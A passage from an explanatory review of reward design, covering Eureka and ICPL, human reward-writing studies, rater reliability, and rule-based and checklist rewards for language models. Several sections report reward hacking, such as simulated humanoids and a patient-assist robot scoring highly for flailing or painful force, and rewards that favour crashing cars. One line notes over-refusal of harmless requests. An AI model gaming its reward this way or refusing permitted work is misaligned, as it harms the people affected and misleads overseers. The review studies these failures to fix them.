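Four numbers describe each orientation. When the object matches the target, the products add up to 1, so the difference is 0 and the reward is 1. An object 30 degrees away from the target earns about 0.71, and one 90 degrees away earns about 0.05. The success measure is much cruder. It only counts how many times in a row the hand brings the object within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a target. An untrained hand almost never manages that, so it can learn little from the success measure, but it can learn from the program's rewards for partial progress.

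After training, a script turns the results into text that Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. It lists the value of each part of the reward at regular points in training, along with the success measure. For this program, the rotation reward stayed near 0.3 for most of training while the count of successes climbed to 9.29. The prompt also contains general advice, such as rescaling or discarding a part of the reward whose value never changes. GPT-4 uses the reflection and the advice to write 16 revisions of the best program.

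Here, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and the new policy scored 10.43. But the penalty shrinks as the speed rises past 5. The program subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which is close to 1 just above that threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The search selects programs by the scores of their policies, so it can keep a program with a mistake like this as long as the score goes up.

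One run of Eureka lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for each task, which allows up to 400 candidate programs. Without the reflections, the average score on nine standard tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Revision also worked better than sampling alone, since two rounds of 16 programs beat a single round of 32.

### A score that someone had already written

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of simulated robot, from four-legged walkers to pairs of hands. They compared its rewards with ones written by reinforcement learning researchers for the same tasks. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the researchers' on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

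The first figure matches 24 of the 29 tasks, made up of all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. On these, Eureka beat or equalled the experts, so the 83 per cent includes ties. The second figure comes from a normalised score:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the success measure. If that training scores 2, the expert's reward 6 and Eureka's 8, the normalised score is 6/4, or 1.5, which counts as a 50 per cent improvement. The score becomes very large when the expert's reward does barely better than Sparse. One Eureka reward for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. This reduces the effect of outliers but also hides how badly Eureka did on any task where it fell below Sparse.

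Effort was not matched between Eureka and the experts. The learning algorithm's settings suited the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could try hundreds of programs, guided by the score. Some of the expert rewards were also easy to beat, and experts are known to make errors. In one task, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The expert's reward led to success 11 per cent of the time, and after one round of revision by Eureka the rate was 91 per cent.

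Eureka needed the success measure to make these selections. For the cabinet, the measure is one line of code that returns 1 once the door's position passes 0.39. For a running humanoid, it is the distance gained at each step. An overseer who can write such a measure has already specified the task. Eureka then finds a reward that is easier to learn from, which is valuable, but it relies on the overseer to define success.

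Ma and colleagues ran one trial without the measure. A person watched the humanoid run and typed comments in everyday language to replace the automatic reflection. Twenty other people then compared the resulting runner with the fastest one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained on comments, which was slower but had a visibly more stable gait.

### Preference labels instead of the score

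In-Context Preference Learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with an overseer's choices throughout the search. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six working reward programs and the simulator trains a policy on each. The overseer watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The programs behind those two videos go back into the prompt, along with a record of how their parts changed during training and a description of how the winning program has changed since earlier rounds. The language model then writes six new programs.

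This is the closest existing test of written code against preference labels, because Yu and colleagues counted the overseer's work in comparisons. With K videos, finding the best takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining K − 1 videos takes another K − 2. After N rounds, choosing among the N winners takes N − 1 more. The total is

N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = (K − 1) × 2N − 1

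For K = 6 and N = 5, this is 5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49.

These 49 comparisons convey less than 49 bits. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst from six videos, so five rounds and a final choice among the five winners have 30^5 × 5 possible outcomes. That is about 120 million outcomes, or about 27 bits, which is far too few to specify a reward program. The rest of the program comes from the task description, the simulator's variable names and what the language model learned before the experiment.

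The competing methods, PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, train a neural reward model from scratch on comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did. Yu and colleagues simulated the overseer in the main test. They used the task's success measure to choose the best and worst programs for ICPL, and the experts' more detailed rewards to label pairs of runs for the other methods. For each number of comparisons, the table shows the best result from the three reward-model methods. Higher scores are better on every task, and a perfect score is 0 for the quadcopter and the robot dog and 1 for the cabinet.

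| Task | Reward model, 49 | Reward model, 150 | Reward model, 1,500 | Reward model, 15,000 | ICPL, 49 | Code without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Balance a ball | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 | 499 |
| Hover a quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.96 | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Steer a robot dog | −1.34 | −1.38 | −1.21 | −0.73 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
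| Run as an ant | 5.99 | 7.88 | 9.36 | 8.54 | 12.04 | 9.35 |
| Run as a humanoid | 3.67 | 4.31 | 4.08 | 6.16 | 9.23 | 8.31 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn an object (Shadow hand) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 | 9.48 |
| Turn an object (Allegro hand) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 25.03 | 23.88 |

On the seven harder tasks, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat every reward-model method, even those with 15,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold. They also ran a version of Eureka that receives the actual scores, with six programs per round. Its results were similar to ICPL's, at 10.86 for the ant and 25.25 for the Allegro hand. Replacing exact scores with a best and a worst choice therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, at least when the choices are never wrong.

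### What the comparison holds equal

The last column of the table gives the results when GPT-4 wrote 30 programs without feedback and the best one was selected by score. These results matched or beat those of the best reward-model method on every task. Most of ICPL's lead over the reward models therefore comes from having a language model write the code, and a smaller part comes from the preferences.

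That smaller part is the difference between the last two columns. Feedback raised the score by 40 per cent for the Shadow hand, 29 per cent for the ant, 11 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the Allegro hand. Results varied widely between repeated experiments. For example, the standard deviations for the humanoid were 0.9 with feedback and 1.6 without, so a gain of 0.9 could easily be chance. The overseer still has some work in the condition without feedback, because finding the best of 30 videos takes 29 comparisons.

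The two methods also started with very different information. The reward models received no task description. For the humanoid, they had to learn from comparisons alone which of 108 unlabelled numbers mattered for speed, whereas GPT-4 received the instruction "run as fast as possible" and a variable called `velocity`. A test that isolated the difference between preference labels and code would give both methods the same prior information, for instance by starting the reward model from a program that GPT-4 had written. Yu and colleagues did not include that condition.

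On the two hand tasks, the reward models barely improved when the number of labeled comparisons rose 300-fold to 15,000, so something other than a shortage of labels probably limited them. Yu and colleagues had adapted these methods to runs of varying length, so they trained the reward models on whole runs instead of short clips of equal length, and SURF lost its data augmentation. The largest gaps in the table are therefore poor evidence about how many comparisons code can replace.

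The scoring also favoured ICPL. Each figure is the best result from five experiments, and the result of each ICPL experiment is the highest hidden score among its 30 policies. This gave ICPL 150 chances at a high score, while each reward-model method had five. Training times differed less. On the humanoid task, ICPL took 16.4 hours, PEBBLE with 1,500 comparisons took 16.6, and PrefPPO took 2.2.

Finally, researchers have trained simulated ants to run and poles to balance for many years, so GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about how to reward these tasks. Ma and colleagues point out that the benchmarks appeared around or after the end of that data in September 2021, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the exact reward code. But general knowledge about robots that run would still help it more on these tasks than on an unusual one.

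### When people did the judging

Yu and colleagues repeated five of the tasks with five volunteers who had no experience of them. They left out three tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out the robot dog, because people could not tell from a video whether it was following its velocity commands, though a program can measure the error in one line of code.

With human choices, the ant scored 11.14, compared with 12.04 with simulated choices and 9.35 with no feedback. The Shadow hand scored 10.74 with human choices, 13.23 with simulated choices and 9.48 with no feedback. For the humanoid and the Allegro hand, scores with human choices were within about 1 per cent of those with no feedback. Yu and colleagues count three of the five tasks as improvements. The human trials used GPT-4o, while the simulated tests used the older GPT-4, so some of the improvement may be due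 to the newer model rather than the volunteers.

The volunteers made mistakes. In the first round of one humanoid experiment, the volunteer chose a policy that scored 4.52 over the best one, which scored 5.94, because the robots ran in slightly different directions and their speeds were hard to compare. The chosen policies in the next four rounds scored 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The search still improved because both first-round policies were fairly good and the volunteer had correctly ruled out the ones that mostly spun on the spot.

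Yu and colleagues also set a task with no success measure, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". A measure based on height alone would have favoured a common trick in which the humanoid lifts one leg, pushes off with the other and then lowers the first to stay airborne longer. In the first round, the volunteer passed over this trick and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs, lowered its upper body and jumped.

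Twenty other volunteers compared a video of this jump with one of the best jump that GPT-4's programs had produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the jump from ICPL. Because all 20 people judged the same pair of videos, the vote is little evidence of how often the method produces a good jump.

The method also takes more of an overseer's time than the number of comparisons suggests. Training takes hours between rounds, and each human experiment lasted two to three days, most of which the overseer spent waiting.

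### Methods after Eureka

Later methods differ mainly in what the language model is given and who judges the result. Text2Reward, which appeared at about the same time as Eureka, gives the language model a short hand-written summary of the environment instead of its source code. A person can then watch the trained policy and ask for changes in ordinary language. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Text2Reward's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

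Such results are hard to compare because each method was tested with its own language model, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplemented 14 methods in one framework and compared six of them on up to 21 tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of programs instead of revising only the best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods' results were hard to distinguish.

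The same work tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to existing methods, and only four clearly helped: giving the language model the last four turns of the conversation, summarising its feedback, ranking candidates by task success, and keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training. Including the environment's source code, the first step in Eureka, was not one of the four.

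On seven of ten manipulation tasks, a language model with a budget of 16 programs did about as well writing them all at once as revising them over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which the first programs had not solved. This fits the ICPL results, where feedback made no difference on the easiest tasks.

Revision also did not make the reward programs more similar to the benchmarks' own rewards, and programs that were more similar did not produce better policies. Ma and colleagues had likewise found that many of Eureka's best rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively.

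### Paying for progress

A single reward program for a long task has to cover every stage of it. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o divides the task into stages, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes a function Φ that estimates from the current state how much of the task is complete. The reward for each step is

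γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if the task is complete

The first two terms have the same form as the change that comparisons of full trajectories cannot detect, because such a change favours no policy over any other. A badly wrong Φ may slow learning, but the best policy is still the one that earns the bonus. The success condition therefore specifies what the overseer wants, and the language model's code only helps the robot learn to achieve it.

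Zhang and colleagues also tried using Φ itself as the reward at every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept going up. This could happen if, for example, a robot has completed 90 per cent of a task and completing it ends the episode. The robot receives 0.9 for every step it waits, and nothing more once it finishes. Under the formula above, with γ = 0.99, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9, or −0.009, so the robot has a reason to finish.

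Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded nearly every time on two of the hardest manipulation tasks, while the methods they compared it with succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. It also beat the environments' expert-written rewards in most cases. All these tasks had a success condition that a program could check, so the results don't show how well the method handles goals that a program can't check, such as a human-like jump.

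### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can judge a video when nobody has written a success measure. In a method called RDA, the model splits the instruction into subtasks and rates still images from each policy's run against those subtasks. Another method, developed for the racing game Gran Turismo, also needs no source code. A language model writes the reward from a description of what the car can observe and do. A vision-language model describes pairs of clips, and a language model picks the better driver in each pair.

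*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* improved RDA by adding five simple design choices. The new version, ERA-U, came second in the overall ranking without using the success measure during its searches. ERA-S, which is identical except that it ranks candidates with the benchmark's own reward, came first. The developers had used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose the design, but the order stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

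The judge can only assess what the images show. Two of the developers rated videos, and their ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation, where a video shows whether a button is down. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids, where success can depend on contact force or on speed during an awkward gait. People inspecting the clips also found that some camera angles hid the relevant part of the scene from the vision-language model, which had rated those clips anyway.

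### High scores for bad behaviour

The human ratings also exposed a problem with the benchmark scores. Of 67 trained humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available score for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The developers then hand-wrote two simple control programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar scores.

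A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The success measure was at least partly at fault. A method that selects rewards by that measure will overlook whatever the measure omits, however good the language model is at writing code. The study is small, with only two raters, who were also authors, but cases this extreme do not need a large panel to judge.

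*medR* (2026) reports another failure, in reinforcement learning from stored clinical data, where no simulator is available to test a reward. When several language models wrote reward code directly from open-ended clinical prompts, the results were consistently poor. Code from GPT-5 reached 0.73 on a survival measure for sepsis but only 0.50 on competence, and *medR* attributes the low competence score to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment. Eureka's first programs were often poor too, but it could test them in a simulator and discard the ones that failed.

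### Judged by people, stored as code

The most convincing results combine the two forms of feedback. People judge behaviour, which they can do even for a jump that nobody knows how to define, and a program stores what the search has learned from their choices. ICPL shows that a small number of comparisons is much more effective when used to select among programs written by a well-informed language model than when used to train a reward model from scratch. It doesn't show that writing a specification is better than comparing behaviour, since its overseer compares videos throughout.

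Other methods combine the two forms of feedback at different stages. In the original version of REvolve, people compare videos of behaviour such as driving, and their choices are converted into Elo ratings that determine which reward programs survive. CARD uses comparisons to test the code before training. It stores successful and failed runs from earlier rounds, and if a new reward program doesn't score the successes above the failures, CARD skips the training. In the matched comparison, CARD used about a tenth of the simulation that other methods needed and performed worse, but by less than such a large reduction would suggest. R* keeps a program's structure and adjusts its numbers with the Bradley–Terry formula, but its comparisons come from programs that a language model wrote, not from people.

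Storing the result as code also lets people check it for mistakes like the one in the programs from Yu and colleagues. In the humanoid experiment described above, the volunteer's first choice subtracts a penalty of 0.01 × exp(−force), along with two similar penalties for unnatural poses and large actions. Each penalty shrinks as the quantity it should discourage grows, so the reward slightly favours more force. The volunteer saw only videos, and the mistake remained through all five rounds, but a programmer who reads the code can correct it by changing three signs.

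## Studies of people: writing specifications and giving ratings

A programmer who notices a wrong sign in reward code can correct it, but most practitioners judge a reward by the agent it produces. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, the same process that Eureka automates. Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing a reward for a task with a known right answer.

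### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

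The experts chose four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. The goal translates directly into [0, 0, 1, 1], and every available algorithm could learn from that reward. But 97 per cent of the experts used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should help the agent learn, such as quenching its thirst.

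The reward [0, 0.9, 1, 1] shows how this can go wrong. It ranks the four conditions sensibly, with hunger and thirst together at the bottom. Suppose the food is four steps from the water and, for simplicity, the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.9 per step. An agent that goes to eat repeats this round:

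| Part of the round | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, only hungry | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Eat until thirsty (ten steps on average) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole round | 18 | 0.76 on average | 13.6 |

Staying at the water earns more, so the best policy under this reward never eats. The simplification favours eating, because an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back. Staying would still earn more if the agent at the water lost its reward to thirst on one step in ten, which would lower its average to 0.81. Going to eat is better only if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is below 10/14, or about 0.71.

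The mistake is to score each moment separately when the learning algorithm adds the rewards up. Booth and colleagues asked the experts to think aloud, and 83 per cent ranked the conditions from worst to best and picked numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert warned that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of searching for food, but still designed the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. If the food is three steps away, the calculation above gives 0.71 per step for going to eat and 0.5 for staying at the water. At nine steps, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, going to eat also earns about 0.50 per step, and the risk of thirst on the way makes staying better.

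Many of the 30 submitted rewards failed in this way. Twenty-five produced the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues counted the other 16, or 53 per cent, as not encoding the task.

They also report that 68 per cent of experts overfitted their reward to a learning algorithm, or 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by a set margin under any of the three. One expert dropped a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2. But the margin was only four steps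 per episode, and each expert had several rewards to compare under three algorithms, so some may have been counted as overfitting by chance.

A larger computational experiment gives firmer evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with a discount factor of 0.99, and again with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). A reward that trains a good agent under one set of conditions may therefore fail under another, even on the same task.

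This study is enough to show that trained people make such mistakes on a problem with four numbers, but it is too small to measure precisely how often. Sampling error alone gives the 53 per cent figure a range of about 36 to 70 per cent. Most participants were doctoral students or advanced undergraduates, and they had one hour. The designers of the ten best-performing agents received a bonus, which encouraged shaping. A team with several weeks and a reviewer might catch the error, but real tasks usually involve more than four numbers, and their instructions rarely include the right answer.

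### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Similar mistakes appear in published work. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. For nine of the reward functions, they could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return than the parked car. This happens when the credit for covering half the route outweighs the penalty for crashing.

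Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured parking over driving. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Five successful trips and one crash add up to zero, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than five trips per crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving by a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

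One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also added up the rewards without discounting, but nearly all the papers used discounting in training, so the trained cars did not necessarily prefer crashing. A designer might also choose a small penalty because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

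Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. But people need no skill in reward design to see that a parked car is better than a crashed one, and checking the rewards against this one preference was enough to show that seven were flawed.

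### Checking a reward against preferences

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends this check to many comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward gives them. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

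Under the driving reward above, a car that succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the rest has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This places it above a parked car, but most people would rank it below. The four options (success, this mixture, parked and crash) make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. But the ranking that was supposed to come from an expert was taken from the task's own measure of success, so the practitioners were given a summary of the right answer. A person's ranking could contain mistakes, and the study did not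 count the time a person would need to produce it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, so that the reward matched the preferences of one of the researchers. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to example landings, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

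The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. In the group of five, the mean and its standard error were both 0.20, which is what one perfect reward and four useless ones would give. People who had the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the job was not quick even with it.

### Finding the cases a designer missed

A ranking can only expose failures in the situations it covers. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that proposes new situations in which a reward may fail. The tool treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and keeps a set of alternative rewards also consistent with it. It then selects the traffic scene in which the designer's next answer should narrow down the alternatives most. The designer sees how the car would behave there and revises the reward.

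He and Dragan tested the tool with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into the left lane. The final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards from sessions that used random or crowded scenes. The experts rated some scenes among the worst even though the car broke none of the study's seven written rules, for example when it narrowly missed another car.

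Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment and used statistical inference to combine them. Across two studies, this method took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and it reduced regret in new environments by 70 per cent. It helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, 30 online workers adjusted sliders until the agent followed a path they had seen, so they had to translate a goal into numbers but not choose the goal.

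### How reliable raters are

Raters can also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the worker had chosen it. The workers noticed 9 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The rejected answer wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, but after the swap the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

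The result suggests that a convincing explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. It does not mean that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary labelling, and the workers had to detect the change from memory because the page no longer showed both answers.

The workers' agreement with existing labels is better evidence of label quality. They agreed with 56 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between AI answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the dataset's own check, researchers and annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect different tastes, but a single reward model cannot satisfy both sides of a real disagreement, and it cannot correct careless ratings either.

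Wu also trained reward models after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks accuracy might not notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to wrong labels. For a small model, the gap halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when about 33 per cent were. Errors on close calls did far more damage than the same number of errors on easy pairs, and close calls are where raters are most likely to make mistakes.

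Clear criteria make raters more consistent. *FARPLS* (2024) tested a labelling tool for robotics with 42 people, who each compared 105 pairs of robot movements. Those who used the tool, which helped them set criteria and notice details, gave more consistent labels than those with a conventional interface, but took longer. Careful raters therefore do some of the work of writing a specification, because they have to decide what matters.

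### What people mean by a preference

Even consistent labels may not mean what the training method assumes. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true return displayed above it as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the robot in the higher-return clip looked clumsy or took an indirect route. These labels are errors only if the return captures everything the overseer cares about, which it doesn't if the overseer also cares about how the robot moves.

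The standard way of fitting a reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they respond to regret instead, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available from the same starting point. Suppose a delivery van costs 1 dollar per block to run. In one clip it drives three blocks towards its destination, and in another, three blocks away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the standard assumption predicts an even split. But driving away wastes 6 dollars, counting the drive back, and most people would prefer the first clip.

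To test the two accounts, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which rewards were amounts of money, and excluded anyone who had not understood it. The remaining participants each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Booth, a co-author of that work, reports in a 2025 talk, *On Specification Data*, that the usual assumption that people judge by total reward does not match how they express preferences, and that regret fits better. If people do judge by regret, fitting a model that assumes total reward will wrongly assign a higher reward to driving towards the destination in itself.

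The experts in Hungry Thirsty made a related mistake when they scored how good each condition was and overlooked how the learner would add up their scores. Booth and colleagues note that in earlier work by Knox and Stone, non-experts who gave an agent feedback during training were similarly short-sighted. Moving from code to ratings therefore doesn't remove the problem, although a developer can change the formula used to interpret preference labels without collecting new labels.

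### Writing and labelling compared

No study appears to have asked the same people to write a reward and to rate behaviour, and then trained an AI system on each. The spacecraft experiment comes close, because Muslimani and colleagues (2026) tested hand-tuned weights and also fitted the same eight weights to 148 preference labels. With the fitted weights, agents landed on the target 50 per cent of the time under the standard training method and 70 per cent under a new method based on the coefficient. The new method's result was significantly better than the 20 per cent for weights tuned by hand without the coefficient, and about the same as the 63 per cent for weights tuned by hand with it.

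The comparison puts the human designers at a disadvantage because they had to infer the researcher's preferences from 15 pairs of videos, while the labels came directly from the researcher. Both approaches also relied on existing code to measure the eight features.

An earlier test comes from data programming, in which people write short programs to label examples instead of labelling them by hand. *Snorkel* (2017) presents a system that estimates how accurate each program is, combines their votes and trains a classifier on the result. Fifteen biomedical researchers attended a workshop on the system, and 14 wrote programs to find married couples in news articles. They spent seven hours on instruction and practice, including two and a half hours of writing. For comparison, the developers used about 2,500 labels, the number that crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

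Models trained using the programs had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on the hand labels. F1 combines the share of reported couples that are correct with the share of real couples that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 100. Eight of the 14 researchers matched or beat the hand-labelled models, but individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. A model trained on the full hand-labelled dataset reached 54.2, so writing programs saved time but produced lower scores than a large set of hand labels. The researchers could all program in Python, and different people produced the hand labels, so the difference in scores could reflect the people as well as the method.

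Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had the same people give ratings and write specifications, although to build comment filters, not to train a policy. Thirty-seven people with no programming experience each had 15 minutes to label examples, 15 to write keyword rules and 15 to write instructions for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues tested each filter on 100 comments the participant had labelled beforehand.

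The written instructions did best, with an F1 score 14 points higher than labelling and 10.5 points higher than rules, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods. As in the comparison between ICPL and reward models, a large language model applied the written instructions, while the labels trained a much simpler classifier, so the results reflect the system used as well as the form of feedback.

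Participants found labelling the least demanding, especially when they knew what they disliked but couldn't describe it. Those with a clear rule in mind were frustrated by having to express it through dozens of yes-or-no choices. Participants were split on which method they would use in real life. Many who could not get GPT-4 to follow their instructions pasted in examples of comments to remove or keep, and four people included more than five examples.

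## Language-model training experiments: principles, rules and rubrics against preference labels

Language-model training experiments can compare the two forms of feedback more fairly than the comment-filter study did. One language model applies written criteria, another learns from preference labels, and each model's feedback trains a separate copy of the same policy. However, preference labels usually also influence the training that uses written criteria, often through a reward model that stays in use or through the data from which the rules were derived.

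### Two early designs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wanted to replace human labels for harmlessness with a short list of principles. In the first stage of their method, Constitutional AI, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle, rewrites it, and repeats the process with other principles.

In the second stage, the model trained on the rewritten answers writes two answers to each prompt. A language model reads both along with one of 16 principles, and the probabilities it gives to the two answers become the label. Anthropic trained the preference model on about 183,000 of these labels and about 135,000 human labels for helpfulness.

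Crowd workers judged the resulting models more harmless than equally helpful models trained on human labels alone. But the workers were told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this instruction lowered the scores of the older models, which often refused to engage. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the principles with the effect of a changed standard for good answers.

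Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) put written rules directly into the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* breaks a safety policy into short propositions, such as "the answer refuses the request" and "the answer passes judgement on the user". A language model estimates the probability p that each proposition is true of an answer, and each proposition has a weight w:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

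Suppose the right response is a polite refusal, with a weight of 2 for refusing and −1.5 for passing judgement. A refusal that lectures the user might have a 0.95 probability of counting as a refusal and a 0.8 probability of counting as judgemental, so the rules add 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7 to its helpfulness score. Without the lecture, the probability of counting as judgemental might be 0.05, and the rules would add about 1.8. OpenAI fitted the weights to synthetic answers so that better answers would outscore worse ones. The helpfulness score still came from a reward model trained on preference labels.

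The resulting model had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. F1 here combines the share of answers that are not unsafe with the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. The model trained on human labels scored lower mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

Both designs have successors. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used a constitution written with members of the public, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) teaches a model the text of the safety policies so that it can reason about the relevant passage before answering. Graded propositions are now used to assess general quality as well as safety, and a language model often writes separate ones for each prompt.

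### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared such criteria directly with reward models. They took 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. The model read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail. Each checklist item is a weighted yes-or-no question, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?"

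The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two answers to each request. The 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the method averaged 25 such scores. When a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a word appears, the program's result counted as much as the 72B model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average over the items won.

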